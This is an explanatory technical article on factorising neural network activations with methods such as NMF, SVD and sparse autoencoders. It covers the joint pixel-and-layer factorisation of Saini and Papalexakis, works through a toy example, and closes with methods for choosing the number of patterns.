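# Matrix factorisation of neural network activations: finding patterns, judging training quality and comparing models

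## Activation matrices and how they are factorised

Matrix factorisation of neural network activations is a family of methods for summarising what happens inside a trained network. An analyst runs many inputs through the network, records the intermediate numbers it computes, arranges them in a large table and looks for a small set of recurring patterns from which to rebuild the table. Researchers use these patterns to see what a network responds to in an image or a text. Some have also tried to use them to judge how well training went or how similar two networks are.

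A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers from the one before. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and applies a simple function to it. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In image networks the function is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Activations after a ReLU are therefore never negative, and much of what follows depends on this.

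Take one layer, run a set of inputs through it, and write each input's activations as a column. The result is the activation matrix A, with one row per unit and one column per input. Here is a toy version with three units and four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The activations for image 4 are twice those for image 1, and the activations for image 3 are the sum of those for images 1 and 2. Two patterns therefore account for all twelve numbers. Pattern 1 activates the units in the proportions (2, 1, 0), and pattern 2 in the proportions (0, 1, 3). The patterns are the columns of a matrix O = [2 0; 1 1; 0 3], where semicolons separate rows. Each row of a second matrix, F = [1 0 1 2; 0 1 1 0], gives the strength of one pattern in each image. The product of the two matrices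 is exactly A, so A = O F. With real activations the match is only approximate, hence A ≈ O F. The squares of the entries of A add up to 52, and the errors below can be compared with this total.

### Two ways to flatten an image network

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, produces a grid of positions at each layer, with several channels at every position, rather than a plain list. Each channel is one learned detector applied across the whole image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels for an image of standard size. The analyst has to choose how to arrange this block into the columns of a matrix.

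Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, unroll the whole block into one column per image. Every combination of channel and position counts as a separate unit, so a hundred images in the VGG-19 layer would give a matrix of 100,352 rows and 100 columns. This keeps the spatial arrangement and gives each image a single strength for each pattern. The columns also stand for the same images whichever layer the analyst picks. However, an ear on the left of one photograph and an ear on the right of another activate different rows, and nothing in the factorisation connects them.

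Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, split the block by position instead. Each position in each image becomes a column holding only that position's channels, so the same hundred images give 512 rows and 19,600 columns. The two ears can then share a pattern. Each row of F, reshaped into grids, gives heat maps of where the pattern occurs in each image. Collins and colleagues call their matrix a "bag of features", because shuffling the positions would not change the result. The layout is lost, so a pattern can pick out wheels but cannot be limited to wheels below a car body.

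The two matrices hold the same ten million numbers, but a whole-layer pattern has 100,352 weights to estimate from 100 columns, while a by-position pattern has 512 weights to estimate from 19,600 columns (though neighbouring positions are far from independent). This probably helps explain why Collins and colleagues could find sensible object parts in sets of as few as five photographs. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods that tie human concepts to network internals, describes a compromise that saves memory by averaging each channel over all positions. This shortens the columns but makes it hard to tell where in the image a concept lies.

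For language models the usual choice is one column per token, a token being a word or a piece of one.

### One problem, several constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that the main methods for pulling patterns out of image networks all solve one problem. Fix the factorisation rank k, the number of patterns the analyst allows (a later section deals with how to choose it). Then find the O and F that make

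‖A − O F‖²

as small as possible. The double bars mean: square every entry of the difference and add the squares up. The methods differ in which O and F they permit.

| Method | Patterns (columns of O) | Strengths (F) |
|---|---|---|
| SVD and PCA | at right angles to one another | any sign |
| k-means | unrestricted | a single 1 per column, zeros elsewhere |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
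| Semi-NMF | unrestricted | no negative entries |
| Sparse dictionary learning | usually of fixed length | few non-zero entries per column |
| Sparse autoencoder | usually of fixed length | few non-zero entries, computed by a trained encoder |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of patterns at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other k patterns approximate the matrix with a lower squared error than the first k. In the toy example, the two singular values, which measure the size of each pattern's contribution, are 6.14 and 3.78. Their squares, 37.7 and 14.3, add up to 52, the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the best single pattern leaves a squared error of about 14.3. That pattern, (0.73, 0.51, 0.46), mixes all three units and approximates image 2 poorly. It gives 1.37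 for unit 1, where the true value is 0, and 0.86 for unit 3, where the true value is 3.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is normally the same computation after subtracting each unit's average activation, so its patterns describe departures from the typical input. Fel and colleagues note that if every photograph of a dog shows the dog's head, the head contributes little variation, and PCA may not identify it as important.

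k-means clustering goes to the other extreme and assigns each input wholly to one pattern, the average of its cluster. With k = 2 the best clustering of the toy data pairs image 1 with image 4 and image 2 with image 3, for a squared error of 5. Image 3 contains both patterns in equal strength, but k-means has no way to express a mixture.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only mixtures that add, so O and F must have no negative entries. The O and F of the toy example meet this condition, so NMF with k = 2 can reach zero error there. As Collins and colleagues observed, NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU, because A then has no negative entries.

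Many layers produce negative activations, particularly in language models, and no product of non-negative matrices can reproduce those. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, define NMF on activations passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Semi-NMF can represent negative values because it constrains only one of the two factors to be non-negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply that constraint to F and let O take any sign, so a pattern can raise some units' activations and lower others', but an input cannot contain a negative amount of a pattern. They also zero all but the largest entries in each column of O, to keep the group of units behind each pattern small. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also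 uses semi-NMF, but encourages sparsity in F rather than O, on the grounds that any one input should contain only a few concepts.

### How NMF finds its patterns

SVD has a standard, exact solution. NMF does not, and in practice a computer improves a guess step by step. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a very simple recipe for minimising ‖A − O F‖² with O ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0. Fill O and F with positive numbers, then alternate between

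F ← F × (OᵀA) / (OᵀO F)

O ← O × (A Fᵀ) / (O F Fᵀ)

where × and / work entry by entry and ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

The update rule for F is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. Ordinary gradient descent would add a small multiple of OᵀA − OᵀO F to F, and the subtraction could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung set each entry's step size to its current value divided by the matching entry of OᵀO F. The subtraction then cancels out, and the update multiplies each entry by the ratio of the matching entries of OᵀA and OᵀO F. Both are sums of products of non-negative numbers, so an entry that starts non-negative stays non-negative without a separate step to enforce the constraint. When the reconstruction is perfect, every ratio equals 1 and the updates stop.

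One step on the toy example shows the speed. Hold O at its true value and start with every entry of F equal to 1. The reconstruction then assigns (2, 2, 3) to every image, with a squared error of 28. The numerator OᵀA is [5 1 6 10; 1 10 11 2], and the denominator has 6 all along its top row and 11 along its bottom row. Dividing gives F = [0.83 0.17 1 1.67; 0.09 0.91 1 0.18], already close to the true [1 0 1 2; 0 1 1 0], and the error has dropped to about 1.15. (Here O was right from the start. In a real run both matrices begin wrong.)

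Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises under these updates. They construct a simple curve that lies on or above the true error everywhere and touches it at the current guess. Moving to the lowest point of that curve cannot increase the true error, and this move is exactly the multiplicative update. *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a supplementary guide to the proofs.

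The updates never increase the error, but they may not reach the lowest possible error. With O fixed, the error is a convex function of F, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the same holds for O with F fixed. The error is not convex in both together, so Lee and Seung claim only a local optimum, a point that small changes cannot improve but a distant choice might. Reaching even a local optimum depends on the starting values. Suppose that in the toy example the two columns of O start out identical, as do the two rows of F. The updates keep them identical, so the product O F never has more than one distinct pattern in it, and the error can never fall below 14.3 although zero is achievable. An entry that starts at zero also stays there, because the updates only multiply it. Analysts therefore start from random positive numbers, and usually repeat the factorisation several times with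 new ones.

### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The methods so far are mostly used with few patterns. Sparse dictionary learning often allows more patterns than there are units, but limits each input to a handful of them. This constraint can change the result even when the data are simple. If we allow three patterns in the toy example but only one per image, the patterns (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3) reproduce A exactly. Image 3, which was a mixture under NMF, is now an example of a third pattern. Both factorisations have zero error, so the choice between them comes from the constraint and not from the data.

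A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is dictionary learning with a trained encoder. In NMF, the algorithm adjusts the entries of F directly, so finding the strengths for a new input requires another small optimisation. An SAE instead learns a function that computes the strengths from the activations, commonly F = ReLU(W A + b), and trains the weights W and offsets b together with O. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, traces the idea to decades of research on sparse coding. The basic version adds a penalty on the total size of the strengths to the squared error. The penalty also shrinks strengths when a pattern is plainly present. A later variant avoids this by keeping only the few largest strengths for each input and setting the rest to zero. According to the survey, the standard dictionary for the middle layers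 of a language model has four to eight times as many patterns as the layer has activations.

In the toy example, an encoder can halve unit 1 to get the strength of pattern 1 and divide unit 3 by three to get the strength of pattern 2. This reproduces F exactly, and it immediately gives strengths of 2 and 1 for a new image with activations (4, 3, 3). Without an encoder, a quick shortcut is to multiply the new activations by each pattern, unit by unit, and add up the products. Mikriukov and colleagues use this method to draw heat maps for new images. However, when patterns share units, activation from one pattern also raises the score of the other. For image 1, the shortcut gives pattern 2 a small positive score even though that pattern is absent, because both patterns involve unit 2.

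### Why additive parts are easier to read

With k = 2, SVD and NMF both reproduce the toy matrix perfectly. They find the same plane in the three-dimensional activation space and differ only in the axes they use to describe it. SVD's directions are (0.73, 0.51, 0.46) and (0.54, −0.01, −0.84), and image 1 is 1.97 times the first plus 1.06 times the second. Unit 3 is inactive for image 1, but SVD produces that zero by cancellation, with the first direction contributing +0.90 and the second −0.90. Someone who studied only the first direction would conclude that image 1 involves unit 3. In NMF, image 1 is pattern 1 with a weight of 1, and pattern 1 does not include unit 3. Because NMF patterns cannot cancel each other, each can be interpreted on its own.

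*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes this geometrically. The activations that a set of patterns can build by addition alone form a cone. In the toy example, images 1, 2 and 4 lie on the edges of the cone and image 3 lies inside it. The paper applies the cone description to every method it lists, including SAEs, but the cone does not really fit PCA, because PCA's strengths can be negative.

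On real networks, the more readable factorisations lose little accuracy. Fel and colleagues applied three of the methods to the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes of ImageNet photographs. For the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. Patterns extracted from different subsets of the images differed by 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. None of these numbers measures whether a person understands a pattern. To assess that, Fel and colleagues rely on example images and earlier studies with human participants.

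The claim also has limits that are clear without experiments. A non-negative pattern cannot show that a unit becomes less active when something appears, even though networks routinely use negative weights and the drop in activity may carry the information. Semi-NMF can show this, but its patterns may then cancel in a unit as PCA directions do, so only half of the argument for readability still applies. Parts that add up are also not guaranteed to mean anything. NMF became known partly for its results on photographs of faces, where it recovers noses and mouths while PCA recovers distorted whole faces. Those faces were small and aligned, which made the task easier, and objects seen from very different angles lack that alignment. Different non-negative factorisations can also fit the same matrix equally well, in which case each will look like a tidy list of parts.

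## Factorising a network's inputs and layers together

Factorising each layer separately gives a separate list of patterns for each one. The lists differ in order and scale, so an analyst has to work out which patterns correspond, and none of them shows what a pattern looks like in the images. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, proposed factorising the images and several layers together, with a single table of pattern strengths for all of them.

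### One F for pixels and layers

Each column again stands for one image. Let D_i hold colour channel i of the images, one row per pixel (greyscale images have one channel, colour photographs three). Let A_j be the activation matrix of layer j, with the whole layer unrolled into a column. The model is

D_i ≈ P_i F for every colour channel

A_j ≈ O_j F for every layer

with no negative entries in any factor. O_j and F have the same meaning as before, and the matching column of P_i gives a pattern's pixels, which an analyst can reshape into a picture. F carries no index because there is only one. The matrices also make sense in the other direction: a column of F describes one image by k numbers, and a row of O_j describes one unit by the patterns it belongs to.

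In its 2018 form, the model minimises a plain sum of squared errors:

J = Σ_i ‖D_i − P_i F‖² + Σ_j ‖A_j − O_j F‖²

This is ordinary NMF on a taller matrix. Stack all the D_i and A_j on top of one another, stack the P_i and O_j in the same order, and J is the squared error of that one factorisation. Lee and Seung's updates therefore carry over directly:

F ← F × (Σ_i P_iᵀD_i + Σ_j O_jᵀA_j) / (Σ_i P_iᵀP_i F + Σ_j O_jᵀO_j F)

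P_i ← P_i × (D_i Fᵀ) / (P_i F Fᵀ)

O_j ← O_j × (A_j Fᵀ) / (O_j F Fᵀ)

Saini and Papalexakis initialise every factor with random numbers between 0 and 1 and add a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero. Only the update for F sums across matrices, so once F is fixed, each layer's O_j depends only on that layer.

Suppose the four images of the toy example have three pixels each, with D = [1 0 1 2; 0 1 1 0; 1 1 2 2]. Then P = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] and the earlier F reproduce D exactly. Pattern 1 consists of pixels 1 and 3 and activates units 1 and 2. Pattern 2 consists of pixels 2 and 3 and activates units 2 and 3. The factorisation links pixels to units directly, without a separate matching step. If P and O start at their true values and every entry of F starts at 1, the numerator is [7 2 9 14; 2 12 14 4]. The denominator is 9 for the top row and 14 for the bottom row, so one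 update gives F = [0.78 0.22 1 1.56; 0.14 0.86 1 0.29].

Sharing F can also narrow many possible factorisations of a matrix down to one. For example, a second layer of two units might have activations [2 1 3 4; 1 2 3 2]. On its own, this matrix has many exact factorisations with k = 2. One is useless, because each unit is its own pattern and F is a copy of the matrix. Another is O₂ = [2 1; 1 2] with the F we already have. Only this one remains when the layer is factorised together with the pixels and the first layer, because at k = 2 only one F fits those exactly, apart from the order and scale of its rows.

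The scale of the factors is still not fixed, because doubling a column in every P_i and O_j and halving the matching row of F changes none of the products. In 2020 Saini and Papalexakis added penalties λ_P Σ‖P_i‖² + λ_O Σ‖O_j‖² + λ_F‖F‖², which favour small entries. The penalty on F adds λ_F F to the denominator of its update, and the other penalties work likewise. With λ_F = 1, the denominators in the toy step rise from 9 and 14 to 10 and 15, so every strength is slightly smaller. The 2020 model also requires the columns of P_i and O_j to have length 1. Their 2022 paper, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, makes this requirement optional.

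With a single matrix, requiring columns to have unit length does not affect the fit, because F can absorb the change of scale. When matrices share F, the requirement does restrict the fit. In the toy example, pattern 1 has a pixel column of length 1.41 and a unit column of length 2.24. Once both are scaled to length 1, image 1 needs a strength of 1.41 for its pixels and 2.24 for its activations, but F holds only one number for both. Two patterns can therefore no longer fit the toy data exactly.

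### Where the model can break

J adds up squared errors, so a matrix with more rows or larger numbers has more influence on F. The matrices can differ greatly in size. For example, ResNet-18 is the image classifier in the later experiments, and the version commonly used for 32 × 32 images has 65,536 activations per image after its first group of layers and 8,192 after its last. Each image has 3,072 pixel values.

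Scale matters even more than size. In the toy example, the squared entries of D add up to 18 and those of A to 52. If we multiply the weights and offsets that feed the layer by ten, and divide the next layer's incoming weights by ten, a network with ReLU units gives the same output for every image. But the squared entries of A now add up to 5,200, so the pixels account for only 18 parts in 5,218 and the layer determines F almost entirely.

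The analyst can correct this by normalising each matrix, dividing it by the square root of its sum of squares. Each matrix then has a sum of squares of 1, and its error is the share of that matrix the patterns miss. The published objectives do not include this weighting. Setting the columns of P_i and O_j to unit length does not have the same effect, for the reason just given.

Normalisation cannot align objects that appear in different places in different images. The 2018 experiments used handwritten digits, which sit near the middle of the frame, but objects in ordinary photographs can be anywhere, and a column of P_i can only average over their positions. Early layers have the same problem, and later layers have less of it because their grids are coarser (4 × 4 at the end of this ResNet-18). Collins and colleagues treat every position as its own column, but that is not directly possible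 here because the columns have to correspond across matrices, and a 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 positions while a 4 × 4 grid has 16. The analyst would first have to resize every layer to a common grid.

The most fundamental limitation is that each layer must be a linear function of the same F. The toy layer meets this condition because it only reweights the pixels: unit 1 is twice pixel 1, unit 2 equals pixel 3, and unit 3 is three times pixel 2. Real layers also combine units non-linearly. For example, a deeper unit that computes ReLU(unit 1 + unit 3 − 4) has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it detects image 3, the only image that contains both patterns. With the existing F, the best weights for this unit are 0.09 and 0.45, which reconstruct its activations as 0.09, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.18. This misses 45% of its squared activation and makes the unit look half active for image 2, where its true activation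 is 0. Adding a third pattern, present only in image 3 and with zero weight on every pixel, would restore the exact fit. The number of patterns the joint model needs therefore depends on what the layers compute as well as on what the images contain, and a model with a small k will miss some of the network's non-linear computation.

### Twenty patterns in a ResNet-18

The main demonstration uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses such as trees or fish. Saini and Papalexakis trained a ResNet-18 on it to about 74% accuracy. They then factorised the pixels and three layers for 3,000 images into k = 20 patterns, which took under 15 minutes. They summed each pattern's strengths by class and by superclass, and named the pattern after the superclass with the highest total. They did not use the superclass labels to train the network, but they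 chose as many patterns as there are superclasses, which probably helps the patterns match the superclasses.

Many patterns group related classes. One contains willow, maple, pine and oak. Others contain tulip, rose and poppy; boy, woman, girl and baby; or apple, orange and pear. These groupings are of some interest because the network had learned these only as separate classes.

The 2022 table shows ten coherent patterns and omits the rest for brevity. The 2020 version by Saini and Papalexakis lists all twenty, and the ten missing from the later table include most of the less coherent ones. The pattern named "household electrical devices" contains telephone, cockroach and cup. Lawn mower and camel are grouped under large omnivores and herbivores, and tiger is grouped with motorcycle and bicycle. The top classes in "reptiles" are caterpillar, skunk and worm. Judging by the class names, about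 fourteen of the twenty patterns are coherent. That is still a respectable result, but the 2022 table alone gives too favourable an impression. Neither paper factorises the pixels alone for comparison, and a pattern of sea, plain, cloud and mountain might well appear without any network.

Comparing the units gives a more quantitative test. For each layer, Saini and Papalexakis computed the cosine similarity between every pair of columns of O_j. The similarity is 1 when two patterns use the same units in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. In the toy example, the two patterns have a similarity of 0.5 in the pixels and 0.14 in the layer. In the ResNet-18, patterns also shared fewer units in deeper layers, and the table of similarities came closer to the identity matrix.

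They summarised each table by the average of its largest eigenvalues. All the eigenvalues of such a table average exactly 1, so the average of the largest few is above 1 and falls towards it as the patterns separate. In the toy example, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5 for the pixels, and 1.14 and 0.86 for the layer. A second classifier, VGG-11, showed a similar trend in the 2020 paper. In both networks, the trend covers the layers before the final output, which has far fewer units.

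This fits the usual account of image classifiers, in which later layers separate the classes. Melander and Alaoui (2026) found a compatible result in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, where they decomposed hidden units' contributions to the output instead of their activations. These contributions became sparser and occupied more dimensions in later layers. However, falling overlap need not reflect learned concepts. Any two non-negative patterns will overlap heavily in a layer where most units are active for most images, and will overlap less in a layer with few active units, whatever they represent. Analysing an untrained network in the same way would help to distinguish the two explanations, but neither of the Saini and Papalexakis papers does this.

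Saini and Papalexakis also checked the effect of the penalties. The experiment used λ_P = λ_O = 0.0001 and λ_F = 1, and they repeated it with λ_F at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They compared the resulting F matrices by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced to the comparison of networks. Every pair of settings scored 0.95 or 0.96, which Saini and Papalexakis take as a sign of stability.

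This is a mild test of λ_F because the model can offset a heavier penalty on F by shrinking F and enlarging P and O, whose growth is barely penalised. The four settings are equivalent to penalties of between about 0.0003 and 0.01 on all the factors, set against squared errors from many millions of entries. The scores also barely depend on how far apart two settings are, so they may fall short of 1 entirely because of random starting values. CKA here compares which images are similar in F, so two runs could agree on that and still divide the images into somewhat different patterns.

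### Pixel masks beside LIME and Grad-CAM

Saini and Papalexakis show where a pattern lies in an image by reshaping the pattern's columns of P₀, P₁ and P₂ into a colour picture. They keep the pixels above the median as a mask and lay it over the image in which the pattern is strongest. For the pattern of mountains, castles and bridges, the picture is blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. For the flower pattern, the mask surrounds the petals of a tulip.

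They also find the 30 images whose columns of F are closest to the chosen image's column. The mountain's neighbours include some images from the two tree patterns, and the tulip's include some from the fruit and vegetable pattern. Both results are plausible. Unlike the masks, this part of the analysis describes individual images.

In their 2022 paper, Saini and Papalexakis compared the masks with two established ways of explaining a single prediction, LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME hides regions of an image, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the changes. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how much each channel of a late convolutional layer affects the score of a class, then adds up the channels, weighted by that effect, into a heat map. They could not get LIME to work on 32 × 32 images, so they trained another ResNet-18 on 128 × 128 versions and compared the top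 images of six patterns. For Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and compared the top images of ten patterns.

These comparisons are side-by-side pictures, with no score for agreement. Saini and Papalexakis judge that their masks mostly cover the object, as with an airplane and a frog. They report that for some patterns, such as those led by a cat and a truck, the masks emphasise the background more.

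The update for P_i suggests why, since it contains only D_i and F. With the strengths fixed, a pixel gets a large weight if it is bright in images where the pattern is strong, so a dark cat on a pale sofa will produce a mask of the sofa. The mask records typical brightness and does not show that the network used those pixels. LIME and Grad-CAM both measure an effect on the prediction, so even a measured resemblance between their maps and a mask would be fairly weak support.

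It is also easy to interpret the masks however one likes. In a 2020 paper, Saini and Papalexakis showed a picture of a willow tree whose right half had the highest weights. They concluded that this half was redundant and that the left half held the useful contours and colours. For the tulip, however, they took the highly weighted pixels to be the ones that mattered. A fair test would set the rule for interpreting the weights before looking at the masks, and choose the images at random.

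### Probing a network with unfamiliar images

In the 2022 paper, Saini and Papalexakis also studied how a network handles images from outside its training classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fed it CIFAR-100 and factorised the result with 20 patterns. They used two variants of the factorisation model, both of which scale each row of F to add up to 1 and push very different images towards different patterns.

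The group-sparsity variant applies the penalty to groups of images. Such penalties usually square a pattern's strengths, sum the squares within each group, take the square root of each sum, and add up the roots. This tends to set a pattern's strengths to zero for a whole group at once. Saini and Papalexakis recommend the variant when the number of groups is known. If class labels define the groups, the analysis is no longer label-free.

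The other variant combines two penalties. Total variation adds up the jumps between neighbouring entries along each row of F, so it depends on the order in which the analyst lists the images. The jumps in the toy row [0 1 1 0] add up to 2, but reordering the images to give [0 0 1 1] reduces the total to 1. The second penalty is tr(FᵀSF), where S has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. (The paper gives S one row per image, but the product requires one row per pattern.) For each image, this penalty multiplies the strengths of each pair of different patterns and adds up the products. It therefore pushes mixed images towards a single pattern. In the toy example, it would be nonzero only for image 3.

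A factorisation reads activations and never looks at the output, so it cannot tell whether a pattern affects the network's decisions. Melander and Alaoui give this as their reason for decomposing contributions instead. Saini and Papalexakis address it with TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, a method by Been Kim and colleagues that works as follows:

1. Collect images that share a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
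2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
3. Take each image x of a class c, with activations a(x) at that layer, and compute the slope of the class score h_c along v, which is ∇h_c(a(x)) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which the slope is positive.

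A score near 1 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra image. Normally a person has to supply the concept images. Here the patterns supply them, and Saini and Papalexakis suggest this as a use for the factorisation where labelled data are scarce. They discuss these cases:

| Variant | Top CIFAR-100 classes in the pattern | CIFAR-10 classes with the highest TCAV scores |
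|---|---|---|
| Group sparsity | dolphin, whale, plain | ship, airplane, bird |
| Group sparsity | pickup truck, lawn mower, telephone | automobile, truck |
| Total variation | train, bridge, castle | truck, airplane, ship |
| Total variation | cattle, elephant, camel | cat, deer, horse |

The links are sensible, and they are the best evidence in the paper that some patterns correspond to directions the network uses. Saini and Papalexakis read them as a sign that the network truly generalises. But they explain the dolphin pattern by noting that ships, airplanes and birds tend to appear against blue, as do dolphins, whales and open plains. A network that relies on blue backgrounds would produce the same scores, and most people would call that a shortcut.

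How interpretable the patterns look also depends on which ones are shown. The main text displays four of the twenty group-sparsity patterns, but the full tables in the appendix contain many that are hard to name, such as lion, plate and hamster, or dolphin, cockroach and otter. The total-variation variant has one of cockroach, chair and plain.

Including the pixels may be part of the problem. In 2020 Saini and Papalexakis ran the group-sparsity variant on activations alone, again with a CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-100 images. Woman, boy, girl, baby and man formed one pattern, and porcupine, possum, squirrel and raccoon formed another. With pixels included, a camel is grouped with the men and women, and a lion with the boys and girls. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 table omits seven patterns, but the difference is what one would expect if pixels pull the patterns towards colour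 and background. An analyst who mainly wants to know what the layers represent could leave the pixels out of the fit and compute P_i afterwards from the finished F.

### Tensor versions and later work

Saini and Papalexakis planned from the start to move from matrices to tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions. Their 2018 workshop paper, *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, mentions experiments with a tensor model called PARAFAC2 and preliminary results that agreed with the matrix version, but gives no figures. In 2022 they were still using coupled matrices.

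The standard tensor model, CP, would describe every layer as A_j ≈ O diag(c_j) F, where c_j holds one weight per pattern for layer j. All layers share O, which is impossible when they have different numbers of units. PARAFAC2 lets O vary:

A_j ≈ O_j diag(c_j) F, with O_jᵀO_j the same for every layer

*Nonnegative PARAFAC2* (2018) traces PARAFAC2 to Harshman's work in phonetics, where he wanted to factorise several matrices that shared almost, but not exactly, the same factor. *Tracing Network Evolution Using the PARAFAC2 Model* (2019) compares it with CP for networks that change over time, where a pattern should stay identifiable as its members change. The layers of a neural network seem to suit PARAFAC2 too, and the weights c_j would let a pattern strengthen or weaken with depth.

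However, requiring O_jᵀO_j to be the same in every layer also requires the cosine similarity between any two patterns to be the same in every layer. The toy example violates this, with a similarity of 0.5 in the pixels and 0.14 in the layer. An exact PARAFAC2 model also could not represent the falling overlap in ResNet-18, one of the more interesting findings that Saini and Papalexakis report. A tensor version would need a looser constraint.

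In a later paper, *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025) instead write each input as a linear combination of other inputs, just as image 3 in the toy example is the sum of images 1 and 2. This avoids having to name any patterns. Papalexakis's publication list also includes a 2026 paper that uses sparse autoencoders to study uncertainty in language models.

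Tensor methods remain rare in this field. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists three substantive works on interpretability and ranks only tokenisation as less developed among the areas it covers. One of the three, TensorLens, rewrites a whole language model as a single four-dimensional tensor that depends on the input. It describes the computation for that input and does not identify patterns that recur across many inputs.

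Researchers work more actively on sharing F in crosscoders, which grew out of sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers as input, computes one list of strengths and reconstructs each layer from it with a separate set of patterns. This is again A_j ≈ O_j F, but a trained encoder computes F, and there are usually thousands of patterns instead of twenty. With that many patterns, a combination that only a deeper layer detects can have its own pattern, but each layer's reconstruction is still linear in the shared strengths. *fmxcoders* (2026) proposes a factorised form of crosscoder for finding features across layers.

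## Choosing the number of patterns and checking that they recur

Saini and Papalexakis described a ResNet-18 with twenty patterns, while crosscoders use thousands. Neither number is right or wrong in itself. The lowest achievable error never rises as the number of patterns, k, grows, because an extra pattern can have zero strength everywhere. This error reaches zero by the time k equals the number of units or the number of columns, whichever is smaller, because each unit or column can then be its own pattern. Choosing k only to minimise the error would therefore produce a copy of A.

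The non-negative rank, the smallest k at which NMF reproduces a matrix exactly, is not much help either. Real activations vary slightly in every direction, so an exact fit usually needs nearly as many patterns as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The analyst also cannot determine the non-negative rank from the singular values. For example, the matrix [1 1 0 0; 1 0 1 0; 0 1 0 1; 0 0 1 1] has three non-zero singular values, but reproducing it exactly takes four non-negative patterns.

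Analysts usually choose the number of patterns, k, using expert knowledge, according to the review in *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022). Saini and Papalexakis did much the same when they matched k to the number of superclasses. Without such knowledge, analysts look for a bend in the error curve, test how well the patterns predict hidden entries, or check whether the patterns recur when they repeat the factorisation. *A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) calls all existing methods heuristics, and activations can violate the assumptions behind each of them.

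### The bend in the error curve

The simplest way to choose k is to plot the error against it and pick the value after which the error no longer falls steeply. In the toy example from the first section, the squared error is 52 with no patterns, 14.3 with one and 0 with two, so the curve bends at k = 2. This method works when a few patterns are much stronger than the noise.

Activations may not have such a gap. If the contributions of the patterns shrink gradually, from very common features to very rare ones, the curve is smooth and the analyst must pick a point by eye. A clear bend can also mislead. Suppose we add the deeper unit from the previous section, whose activations are 0, 0, 1 and 0, as a fourth row of the toy matrix. The squared entries now add up to 53, and two patterns leave an error of at most 0.45. The bend stays at k = 2, so the analyst would discard the third pattern, the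 only one that represents a non-linear step.

The choice of k also affects which patterns NMF finds. When k increases by one, SVD keeps its earlier patterns and adds a new one. In the toy example, the best single non-negative pattern is the same as SVD's first, which mixes all three units. At k = 2, NMF replaces it with the two patterns that make up the table.

### Predicting hidden entries

A second test is to hide some entries of A, fit the patterns to the rest and measure the error on the hidden ones. If M is a matrix with 1 for visible entries and 0 for hidden ones, the fit minimises ‖M × (A − O F)‖², where × again multiplies entry by entry. Lee and Seung's updates still apply if we multiply both A and O F by M in the same way.

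Suppose we hide the activation of unit 3 for image 3. Its true value is 3. The best single pattern predicts about 0.27. Two patterns predict exactly 3, because the visible entries of image 3 match the sum of images 1 and 2. Three patterns can fit the other eleven entries perfectly whatever they predict for the hidden one, so the prediction depends on the starting values. The error on hidden entries can therefore rise again when k is too large, unlike the ordinary error.

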